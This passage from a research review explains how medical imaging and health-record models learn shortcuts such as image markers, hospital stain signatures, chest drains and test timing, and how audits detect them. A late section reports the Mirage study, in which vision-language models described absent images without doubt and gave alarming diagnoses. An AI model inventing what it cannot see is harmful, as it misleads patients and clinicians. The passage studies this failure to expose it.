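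The researchers looked for artefacts using maps of the image regions that most influenced the score, and a second kind of network that redraws a negative X-ray to look positive, or the reverse. Both methods highlighted the lungs to some extent, so the detector may have learned something about the disease. They also highlighted the left and right markers, the edges of the image, and arrows and other annotations found only in the images from publications. The maps also highlighted the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, where radiologists do not usually look for COVID-19. These regions look different depending on the patient's position and on whether the X-rays enter the body from the front or the back.

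Direct edits to the images gave the clearest evidence. The researchers swapped only the text markers between one positive and one negative patient's X-rays. This multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative patient (a log-odds increase of 13.85) and divided them by about 280 for the positive one (a decrease of 5.63). As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four had a larger effect on the negative image, and none did on the positive one. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the upper corners of the image, where they usually appeared in the positive collection, multiplied the odds by about 700. These figures come from individual examples, so they show that the detector used the cues but not how much its overall performance depended on them.

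DeGrave and colleagues expected better data to solve the problem. Their second dataset took both positives and negatives from the region of Valencia, with 1,596 X-rays of COVID-19 patients and 96,270 others, and the same research team had published both collections. A network trained on it again did well on internal images and badly on outside ones. As in the first dataset, every positive came from one collection and every negative from the other. The negatives were from a single hospital and the positives from several, and the two collections covered different periods, during which equipment and procedures may have changed. No hospital supplied both positives and negatives. In the Physics World interview, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that each institution contribute both.

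Some of the performance that remained in the external test may also come from artefacts. Patient position differed between positives and negatives in the same way in both datasets, so a detector that relied on it would keep some of its accuracy in Spain. Networks trained to recognize the patient's sex or the direction of the X-rays also worked well on outside images. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the detector's performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They measured the half that was lost, but they inferred from the cues that carried over that artefacts explain part of the other half, and they did not estimate how much.

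### Diet from knee X-rays

In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained ResNet18, a small standard network, to predict from knee X-rays who avoided refried beans and who avoided beer. The COVID-19 detectors had a real disease to find, but here there was no plausible way to tell either from the image. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American research project that had also asked its participants about their diet. The AUROC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*.

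A knee X-ray shows no trace of either food, but it does contain much other information about the patient and the clinic. An earlier paper from the same group, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), identified the clinical centre from a knee X-ray with more than 95% accuracy and found that patients and their outcomes differed considerably between centres. For the later study, ZME Science gives accuracies of 98.2% for the centre, 98.7% for sex and 92.1% for race. The model could also identify the manufacturer of the X-ray machine and the year of the image.

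Any of these could produce a modest AUROC for diet. Suppose that 65% of the people who avoid refried beans are women, compared with 40% of those who eat them. A network that recognized only sex would then have an AUROC of (1 + 0.65 − 0.40) / 2 = 0.625, about what Hill and colleagues found. Regional differences in diet would have the same effect if the network recognized the clinical centre. A link between sex and diet might well hold in another town, but a link between one clinic's machine and the local diet would not.

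The researchers tried to remove these shortcuts, for example by removing differences between manufacturers and sites, but the networks still found other patterns. Hill said in Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* that a network prevented from learning one cue will pick up another that it had previously ignored. This is a problem for any remedy that requires a complete list of the artefacts. The result is weaker evidence about diagnostic models because, as the researchers note, a network that can learn to recognize a clinic does not necessarily use that information when it is trained for something else. Also, when a task has no real signal, a network can learn only shortcuts, whereas a diagnostic model can also learn from a fracture or a worn joint. The result applies more directly to research that uses networks to discover new signs of disease. An AUROC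 of 0.73 on thousands of patients is easily statistically significant, and if the label had been more plausible than beer drinking, the result might have been mistaken for a discovery.

### Hospital signatures in pathology slides

Pathologists diagnose most cancers from thin slices of tissue stained with hematoxylin (purple) and eosin (pink). Laboratories differ in how they preserve the tissue, how long they leave it in the stain and which scanner they use. Much research on reading these slides by computer relies on The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), an American archive of more than 20,000 digital slides from many hospitals.

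In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) studied slides from more than 3,000 patients in the archive, covering six types of cancer. A network identified the contributing hospital with an average AUROC between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. Because the hospitals treated different patients, the network could have recognized a hospital by its typical tumours, but a second network given only the patients' clinical characteristics averaged just 0.623. Most of the signature therefore seems to come from how the slides were prepared and scanned.

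The usual countermeasure is stain normalization, which adjusts the colours of every slide to a common standard. Howard and colleagues tried several versions, including conversion to greyscale, and the average AUROC for identifying the hospital stayed above 0.850 with each of them. Slides from different hospitals also differed in texture, measured by how neighbouring pixels vary together, and normalization changed these measures little. The researchers also added an artificial staining artefact to some slides from a single hospital and trained a network to pick those out. Greyscale conversion lowered its AUROC only from 1.00 to 0.934.

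A model can use a recognizable hospital as a shortcut when that hospital's patients differ from others in whatever the model is supposed to predict, as they usually did in TCGA. Among the breast cancer patients, age, ancestry, tumour subtype, mutations in the gene TP53 and progression-free survival all varied between hospitals. The disease progressed within three years in most patients at only two of the larger contributing hospitals. One of the two, Christiana Healthcare, was also the hospital whose slides the network could separate most clearly from the rest. A model that predicted a bad outcome for every slide that looked like Christiana's would often be right within the archive without using any information about the tumour.

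Howard and colleagues compared two ways of testing models to measure how much such shortcuts had inflated published results. Researchers commonly split the patients at random into three parts, train on two, test on the third and rotate, so slides from the same hospital end up in both the training and test sets. In the alternative, which they call preserved-site cross-validation, all slides from one hospital go into the same part, so no hospital appears in both sets. Assigning whole hospitals at random could leave one part with nearly all the patients who have a certain mutation, so Howard's team used an optimization method to keep the proportions as equal as possible.

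They trained models to predict 58 characteristics, such as mutations, tumour stage and survival. Using different hospitals for training and testing reduced the AUROC by 0.069 on average and by 0.291 in the worst case. With a random split, which put slides from the same hospital in both sets, the models could predict 56 of the characteristics. Separating the hospitals lowered the AUROC for 51 of these, and the models no longer predicted 20 of the 56 detectably better than chance.

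Some of that decline may come from unfamiliar stains rather than a shortcut. Even a model that reads only the tumour can do worse on slides with an unfamiliar stain, and the comparison can't separate this effect from a shortcut. Zech and colleagues could separate the two because they varied the prevalence and kept the hospitals the same. The distinction matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether a mutation is visible in a slide at all, but less to a hospital considering whether to buy the model, because performance at a new hospital is lower in either case.

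*Biased data, biased AI* compares two encoders with the same structure on 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions. The representation from the encoder trained on ordinary photographs identified the institution with 70% accuracy, while the one from the encoder trained to classify cancer types on TCGA slides did so with more than 86%. Neither encoder was trained to recognize hospitals. The difference is consistent with an encoder picking up hospital signatures while learning to tell cancers apart, but an encoder trained on tissue may simply describe every aspect of a slide better, including the stain.

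### Pathology foundation models in 2025 and 2026

Developers have since moved to foundation models trained on far larger and more varied collections of slides. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten publicly available models and found that all of them still strongly encoded the hospital a slide came from. Their representations grouped slides by hospital more than by biology, and a classifier predicted the hospital from them more accurately than the type of cancer. According to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the classifier identified the hospital with 93% to 99% accuracy for nine of the ten models.

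The study introduced a *robustness index* to compare the models. As *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) explains it, one takes a sample, finds the k samples whose representations are most similar to it (25, for instance), and divides

number of neighbours of the same biological class / number of neighbours from the same hospital

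If 15 of the 25 neighbours show the same type of tissue and 20 come from the same hospital, the index is 15/20, or 0.75. A value above 1 means that biology affects which slides look alike more than the hospital does. Of the ten models, only Virchow2 exceeded 1, and only slightly.

Classifiers do not necessarily use the hospital information that their encoders capture, so the 2025 study also examined the mistakes of classifiers built on these encoders. When a classifier assigned a slide to the wrong type of cancer, it was typically because the data included similar-looking slides of that other type from the same hospital.

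Later tests used more models and more hospitals. PANDA-PLUS-Bench reports that Kömen and colleagues evaluated 20 foundation models and obtained robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877, so none was fully robust. Models trained on more data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.692. Normalizing the stain and then correcting the representations for differences between hospitals did not eliminate the drop in performance between hospitals.

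A benchmark called PathoROB now makes such comparisons easier. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) says it contains three datasets with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. Some differences between centres are visible to the naked eye. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) shows sample images of the same tissue type side by side, and the lymph node slides from one Dutch hospital are markedly more purple than those from another.

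The most recent results suggest that developers can weaken the signature considerably. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) further trained existing foundation models to reduce the effect of stain and scanner differences. Every model's PathoROB index rose, by 0.048 to 0.366, and the values converged on about 0.9, with the lowest-scoring models gaining most. Neighbouring slides matched in biological class almost as well as before. However, the index depends only on which slides lie closest together. A last layer can use any direction in the representation, even one that barely affects the distances between slides, so a model with a high index could still learn to rely on the hospital if one hospital supplied most of the cancers in the training set.

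## Failures caused by clinical care and patient selection

A chest drain, a pen mark or a blood test at three in the morning results from a clinician's decision about a particular patient, so it contains real clinical information. Scanner artefacts, by contrast, are much the same for every patient examined, ill or healthy. Traces of clinical decisions also differ between patients in the same hospital, so training and testing on separate hospitals, as Howard and colleagues did with pathology slides, does not expose a model that relies on them.

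### Chest drains and untreated patients

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues discovered the drain problem by looking through a network's mistakes. They took a DenseNet-121 that another researcher had trained on the NIH's chest X-rays, and a radiologist reviewed examples of its false positives and false negatives. Many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without a drain. The radiologist then labelled the pneumothoraces in the test set by whether they showed a drain. (The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct.)

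| Pneumothorax cases | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | |
| With a drain (80% of cases) | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a drain (20%) | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this *hidden stratification*. A label such as "pneumothorax" covers several clinically different kinds of case that nobody has labelled separately, so a model can perform well on average while failing on one of them. Here the average mostly reflects patients already being treated, who are usually out of danger, while an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

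The detector misses pneumothoraces mainly in untreated patients because it estimates a lower probability of disease when there is no chest drain. Suppose that it finds 95% of pneumothoraces with drains and 50% of those without. If 80% of the cases in a test set have drains, it finds 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86% of them. Hardly any patients who have just arrived at an emergency department have a drain yet, so it finds only about half of their pneumothoraces.

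However, a gap between subgroups does not prove a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a hip fracture network with an AUROC of 0.994 that found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, presumably because subtle fractures are hard to see. Some undrained pneumothoraces may likewise be hard to see, because doctors can choose not to drain small ones. The gap also depends on which healthy patients each subset is compared with. If both subsets had been compared with the same healthy patients, the overall AUROC would be the weighted average of the two subset AUROCs, which is 0.91 and not 0.87, so the comparison groups probably differed.

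In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) controlled the comparison more tightly. They trained a DenseNet-121 on CheXpert images, half of which showed a pneumothorax. Each test set had 300 images with a pneumothorax and 300 without. Only the pneumothorax images differed between test sets, and none of the others showed a drain. The table gives the AUROC after training on 24,000 images.

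| Test images from | All pneumothoraces drained | Half drained | None drained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.847 | 0.810 | 0.767 |
| NIH | 0.811 | 0.744 | 0.655 |

Nobody in the right-hand column has a drain, so the network has to find the pneumothorax some other way. Increasing the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 images raised all the scores but left most of the gap between the outer columns, which fell from 0.104 to 0.080 on CheXpert and from 0.171 to 0.156 on the NIH images. The NIH results also show how an external test can mislead. A developer who tested only on the mixed set would have seen the score fall from 0.810 to 0.744 and might have blamed unfamiliar equipment, without learning that the network did much worse on untreated patients.

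### Labelling the drains

Neither the NIH collection nor CheXpert came with drain labels, so these experiments required someone to check the images for drains. Missing labels are a common obstacle, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the subgroups in which medical models fail do not always match the information most readily available to developers.

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues had two data science students with no experience of medical imaging label drains in CheXpert images. The students learned what drains look like from published guides, labelled the images independently, then discussed their disagreements and discarded any images they could not agree on. They continued until they had 300 pneumothorax images with drains. A later set of non-expert labels, NEATX, covers 3,709 NIH images of patients with a pneumothorax.

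Researchers who need drain labels for other patients usually train a second network to supply them. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes one that found every drain in held-out NEATX images, with an overall accuracy of 97.1%. But if every NEATX patient has a pneumothorax, that test cannot measure how well the network detects drains in patients without a pneumothorax, and the paper warns that the network's labels may contain errors. Pedersen and colleagues used labels from another network trained on NEATX. It marked 10,494 of the 22,931 test images without a pneumothorax (46%) as showing a drain, which seems too many even though drains also remove fluid. Kina and Petersen trained their own drain classifier for CheXpert, but it reached an AUROC of only 0.84 on 60 test images, so they kept only the X-rays with very high or very low drain scores.

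Despite these problems, the main finding does not depend on one person's labels. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) searched the radiology reports of another collection, MIMIC-CXR, for terms such as "pigtail catheter" and "chest tube", then trained a network on the resulting labels and used it to mark the drains in the NIH images. Its results closely matched those of Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. Any random labelling errors would mix patients with and without drains, making the gap look smaller than it is.

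Other developers may never hear of such labels. In *In the Picture*, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues point out that shortcuts and annotations found after a dataset's release are often missing from its documentation. Some of CheXpert's creators later helped write a detailed description of the dataset, but the original dataset does not link to that description.

### Pen marks, rulers and the skin around a lesion

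Dermatologists photograph moles through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light, and surgeons often mark the skin with violet ink before they operate. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested whether the ink affects a melanoma-detection network approved as a medical device in Europe. They used three sets of images, each with 130 pigmented lesions, to compare the network's output with and without markings. The ink raised the melanoma scores of harmless moles, according to Healio's *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019). Specificity, the share of harmless moles that the network correctly clears, fell significantly.

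This is more direct evidence than the drain comparisons, because ink on the surrounding skin does not change the mole. The harm also differs, since the network's extra errors affected people already in a dermatologist's care, who might have a harmless mole surgically removed.

Restricting the data to cancers may not solve the problem. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* kept images with ink markings because all its lesions were melanomas that needed surgery, so false alarms on harmless moles were less of a concern. The paper acknowledges a theoretical risk that doctors outline the more suspicious melanomas, such as thick ones. The ink could then help a network tell invasive melanomas from in situ ones.

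Rulers are a similar cue. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) cites work by Mikołajczyk and colleagues that found ruler marks and black image frames to be strongly correlated with whether a lesion was malignant. The large public ISIC-2020 dataset contains rulers, frames, pen marks, hair and drops of gel. (Coloured patches, another object in skin photographs, come up later with last-layer retraining.)

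Objects like these might let a network classify skin lesions without seeing the lesion. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, tested this by hiding more and more of each image. They used 2,594 images from the ISIC archive and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. In one version they blacked out the lesion but left its outline. In the next, a black rectangle hid the outline too. In the last, the rectangle covered at least 250 by 250 pixels of a 299 by 299 image, or about 70% of it, which also hid the size of most lesions. They trained and tested a new network on each version.

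The AUROC fell as Bissoto and colleagues hid more of each image, but even with the largest rectangles it stayed well above chance and exceeded 0.67, the figure that 157 German dermatologists had reached on a benchmark of 100 complete images. The same pattern appeared when the networks were trained on ISIC and tested on the Atlas, so whatever they used was present in both collections. As a check, a network was also trained on entirely black images, and it scored exactly 0.5.

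The comparison with dermatologists is limited because the doctors judged different images and could not train on that collection. The area outside the rectangle may also contain useful medical information. Bissoto and colleagues think this unlikely, since the checklists that doctors use refer only to the lesion. But the melanoma paper that kept marked images lists the lack of surrounding skin in its close-ups as a limitation, because it made sun damage and other pigmented lesions hard to assess. A network could legitimately use either of these signs. The experiment shows that the edges of these images predict the diagnosis, but it does not separate the effect of sun-damaged skin from that of rulers. A network that can see the lesion may also rely less on the edges.

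In a second experiment, Bissoto and colleagues gave networks maps of the features that dermatologists look for, such as the pigment network and small globules. Networks given only these maps and the lesion's outline did worse than networks given only the skin around the lesion. Adding the maps to the complete images did not improve performance either. The ISIC maps were not very detailed, which may partly explain these results.

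Case selection may also have inflated performance on the Atlas, where a seven-point checklist that dermatologists use to score lesions reached an AUROC of 0.917. Bissoto and colleagues suspect that the editors picked many of the cases because they illustrated the checklist's features well. A model tested on such a collection would perform better than it would in a clinic, where patients are not selected for how clearly their lesions show these features.

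### Test orders in health records

Most measurements in an electronic health record exist because somebody decided to make them. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied how well those decisions alone predict three-year survival, using 272 common laboratory tests in all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year. For 233 of the tests (86%), having had the test ordered was significantly associated with survival, whatever the result. They then compared each test's result with its timing, including the hour, the day of the week and how often doctors had ordered it. Timing predicted survival more accurately than the result did for 118 of the 174 tests compared (68%).

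The time of a blood test can predict death because of hospital routine. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, staff take most blood samples early in the morning, so that the results are ready for the ward round three or four hours later. A sample taken at another hour often means that a patient has alarming symptoms. The same review describes how researchers misread such a pattern by attributing a daily rhythm in the blood glucose of critically ill patients to the body clock. Others later traced the rhythm at least partly to more intensive sampling of the sickest patients.

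Deleting the times from the data does not remove this information, because gaps in the record also reflect clinicians' decisions. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model that uses 39 blood measurements, which hospitals rarely take all at once. The developers trained a separate model to estimate the missing values. They acknowledge that the pattern of measurement is still partly accessible to the prediction model, and they ran control analyses to find out how much it contributes.

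Clinicians' decisions can also affect the label. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* gives an example from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Patients can receive expensive fluid containing albumin or cheaper salt solutions. Because billing codes depend on cost, patients who get albumin are more likely to have a sepsis code, while only the most severe cases among those given salt solutions get one. A model trained to predict the code would therefore partly predict the choice of fluid.

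The quantity of data about a patient is a further clue to illness. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. They graded the patients on the anaesthetists' scale of physical status, on which class 1 means healthy and class 4 means severe, life-threatening disease. Class 4 patients had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as class 1 patients, and medication orders on 6.85 times as many. Investigators who include only patients with plenty of data therefore select the sick. If they apply that rule to their cases but not to their controls, the length of the record alone will separate the two groups. (Recruitment causes similar trouble in the cough studies discussed later.)

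### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But another program in the project, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

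The rule was true of the data. Doctors knew that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 25% would die at home, while 11% of all pneumonia patients die. The records contain almost only the first outcome. A model therefore learns

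p(death | asthma, intensive care) = 5%

while the decision to send a patient home depends on

p(death | asthma, treated at home) = 25%

The model would rank asthmatic patients as lower risk than average and recommend treating them at home. Testing it on held-out or external data would not reveal the error if the asthmatic patients in those data had also received intensive care.

The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same rule, that asthma lowers risk. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing the asthma variable or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they decided against using the networks on patients because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women had done well only because doctors treated them aggressively, the networks might have learned that pregnancy also lowers risk. The project chose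 logistic regression, which had learned the asthma rule too, but whose weight for asthma anyone could see and change.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more flexible readable model to 14,199 patients from the project. It adds up a separate curve for each variable and for a few pairs of variables:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The model's AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. A doctor can inspect each of its curves and redraw it. The asthma effect appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients, and the researchers suspect the same cause. Risk was also lower for patients whose blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, was not measured, probably because doctors do not order the test for people who look well.

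Deleting only the asthma variable may not fix the problem, because wheezing and chronic lung disease remain in the data and a model could use them to identify many of the same patients.

### When a trace of care is a legitimate signal

The asthma rule would be harmless in a model that predicts how many intensive care beds a hospital will need, as long as asthmatic patients continue to receive intensive care. Agniel and colleagues also conclude that healthcare processes can provide insight into a patient's health if researchers model them explicitly. Whether a cue is a harmful shortcut therefore depends on the decision the model will inform. It helps to ask whether the cue is available before that decision and whether its link to the disease will persist once people act on the model's output.

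| Cue and purpose of the model | Available before the decision? | Does the link survive use? |
|---|---|---|
| Chest drain, to find new pneumothoraces | No, it follows the diagnosis | No, new patients have no drain |
| Surgical ink, to decide whether to remove a mole | Usually not, it follows the decision to operate | No, if clinics mark moles for other reasons |
| Hour of a blood test, to forecast survival | Yes, if the test comes before the forecast | Only while ordering habits stay the same |
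| Asthma, to decide who can go home | Yes, it is in the patient's history | No, going home ends the care that lowered the risk |

Checking timing alone would not have caught the asthma rule, since doctors know about a patient's asthma on arrival. The second question extends the rule of thumb from Jones and colleagues, who ask whether a link will hold where the model is used. A link can hold for the intended hospital and patients until the model changes how those patients are treated. Asthma patients' risk is lower "only if we treat them quickly and aggressively", according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*.

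A sepsis alarm needs to be checked both for reliance on doctors' existing suspicions and for deterioration in use. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures and antibiotics, so a model that uses those orders can predict sepsis well without giving the doctor any new information. Developers can test for this by evaluating only the predictions made before the first such order. A model that passes this test may still deteriorate in use. If its alarms prompt nurses to take cultures from many more patients, a culture order will no longer mean that a doctor suspected sepsis, and a model trained on the old records will overestimate the risk for patients with such an order.

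## How shortcuts are detected

People found most of the shortcuts described so far by looking closely at the data. A radiologist reviewed the pneumothoraces that a network had missed, and Zech and colleagues discovered Mount Sinai's inverted images by paging through them. Researchers have since built more systematic checks. Some need only the dataset, so a developer can run them before training a diagnostic model.

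### Auditing a dataset before training

In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025), Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues present G-AUDIT, a method for finding attributes that a model could use as shortcuts. A shortcut must correlate with the label, and the model must be able to infer it from the input. G-AUDIT measures how far each attribute recorded in a dataset, such as the patient's age or the year of the image, meets these two conditions. It extends *Data AUDIT* (2023), which screened only images, to text and tables.

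The first measure, *utility*, is the amount by which knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label:

utility = H(y) − H(y | a)

H is the entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. In the invented archive of 1,000 X-rays, 10% of the patients have a pneumothorax, so H(y) is 0.47 bits. Knowing whether there is a drain lowers it to 0.18 bits on average, which gives the drain a utility of about 0.29. (G-AUDIT also corrects for the information that an attribute with many values appears to carry by chance.)

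The second measure, *detectability*, uses a network trained to predict the attribute from the input. Detectability is the amount of information that the network's predictions on held-out cases provide about the true attribute. Because a network might predict that a patient has a drain by detecting the pneumothorax, Drenkow and colleagues train separate predictors on diseased and healthy patients. They do not separate the patients when the label is a consequence of the input, as when a model forecasts death from a patient's conditions, because that would create a collider correlation. Among patients who died, for example, those without wounds are more likely to have had a serious disease, even if wounds and disease are unrelated in the population.

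On the 25,331 training images of ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin lesions, the audit for telling malignant from benign lesions gave these scores:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

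The top three attributes have nothing to do with the patient. Drenkow and colleagues had resized every image to the same dimensions, but the networks could still predict the original height and width, probably because the camera or clinic left other traces. Probing a trained lesion classifier would have put sex above image width, because the probe recovered sex with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.768, against 0.583 for width. Sex is easier to recover partly because it has only two possible values, and in any case it barely predicts malignancy in this dataset.

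To estimate how much a utility of only 0.05 could reduce performance, the researchers added an obvious artificial marker to the images and set how strongly it correlated with the label. They then trained a classifier and tested it on images where the marker indicated the wrong label. With a marker as informative as the year or the image size, the AUROC was about 0.2 lower than on images that kept the training correlation. This is an approximate worst case, since a real attribute is harder to see than the marker and the correlation would not reverse completely at a real hospital.

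The method produced similar warnings for other kinds of data. In 34,386 intensive care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. In clinical notes labelled for stigmatizing language, the medical specialty was more informative than the patient's race or sex for two of the three tasks. Unequal treatment by race or sex remains possible, because all the obstetric patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

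An audit of this kind identifies candidate shortcuts but cannot establish that a model will use them. A genuine risk factor that is visible in the image also scores high on both measures, so somebody with clinical knowledge has to review the list. The audit can also only score attributes that somebody has recorded. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that it would have found the chest drain problem automatically, but at first nobody had recorded the drains.

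### Networks trained to find one artefact

Image contrast and sharpness rarely appear in a dataset's records. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, looked for them with networks they call shortcut detectives. They took 46,894 X-rays without findings, split them at random into two halves and altered the contrast of one half. A network that can tell the halves apart must have learned contrast, because there is no disease to learn. They trained a second kind of detective on sharpness in the same way.

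The researchers then tested each detective in two ways on COVID-19 data from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital group whose positive and negative cases came from the same hospitals and months. They expected no shortcut in the original images, so a working detective should fail to separate positives from negatives, and the AUROCs were close to chance, between 0.47 and 0.56. When they altered the contrast or sharpness of one class, a working detective should separate the classes perfectly, and all of them did.

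A detective that has never seen COVID-19 should score about 0.5 on any COVID-19 dataset, unless positives and negatives differ in contrast or sharpness. These are the AUROCs for four datasets:

| Dataset | Sharpness detective | Contrast detective |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx, a public compilation | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| BIMCV, 11 hospitals in Spain | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| MIDRC, many institutions | 0.45 | 0.53 |

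Only COVIDx has a serious problem. The contrast detective also separated real X-rays from synthetic ones almost perfectly, even though the synthetic images look realistic. Adding synthetic images to only one class would therefore create a new shortcut.

Detectives need no attribute labels, but each one finds only the property its makers thought to look for. The result of 0.5 on the Henry Ford data shows that the detective does not respond to COVID-19 itself, but only if those data have no contrast differences. Zhang and colleagues infer that they have none from how the hospitals collected the data and from the stable performance of a model trained on them.

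### Removing or swapping the image

The simplest check on a trained model is to remove the evidence it should depend on and see whether it still performs well. Bissoto and colleagues did this by hiding skin lesions. This check has also become important for *vision-language models*, which answer written questions about images, because the wording of a question can itself be a shortcut.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked such models 200 questions about images that they never supplied. The models included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and variants of these. On average, each described the nonexistent image without expressing any doubt more than 60% of the time. For most of them, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% when the researchers added an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, which is a kind of instruction common in model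 evaluations. The researchers also asked Gemini-3-Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of missing image, including a skin photograph and a heart tracing, 200 times each. It reported diseases far more often than normal findings, and its common answers included melanoma and heart attack. If an upload fails, a patient could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis that isn't based on any image.

The researchers then ran four models on six established benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images. They define

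mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

and report averages of 70% to 80% per model. The scores for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top. Part of this is ordinary guessing. VQA-RAD, the radiology benchmark, consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that gets 80% right with the images would have a mirage score of about 63% by tossing a coin.

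The table uses the published counts for two medical benchmarks with five answer options each, where chance accuracy is 20%. The last column refers to "cleaned" versions, from which Asadi's team removed every question that any of the three models had answered correctly without the image.

| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | With images, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy), GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
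| MicroVQA, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (general medicine), GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |

All three models do far better than chance without seeing anything. The counts do not quite support the paper's strongest claim, though, which is that for every model and benchmark the accuracy without images exceeded what the images added. For Gemini-3-Pro the images added 36.7 points on MicroVQA and 39.9 on MedXpertQA-MM, more than it scored without them. (The counts come from the cleaning step, which may have been a separate run.)

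Scores on the cleaned benchmarks also need careful interpretation. Cleaning removed 77% of MicroVQA, but if three models guessed independently and at random among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of the questions. Cleaning therefore discards many sound questions along with the compromised ones. It may also remove questions that a model could have answered from the image, so a score near chance on the remainder does not show that the model cannot interpret images. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the cleaned benchmarks only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

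In one experiment, they trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays, without any images. On held-out questions, it outperformed every much larger multimodal model they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The answers must therefore be partly predictable from the wording of the questions and options. Because of this shortcut, scoring above radiologists on the benchmark is not evidence of skill in reading X-rays. The experiment does not show that the larger models used the same shortcut, since nobody had trained them on those questions with the images removed.

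A common way to filter out questions that can be answered without the image is to tell a model that the image is missing, ask it to guess, and discard the questions it gets right. Asadi and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks. On all three, the model was less accurate when told the image was missing than when the image was left out without comment, so the method misses some questions that the model can answer without the image. They suspect that the model works differently when it responds as if an image were present, but they did not examine its internal workings.

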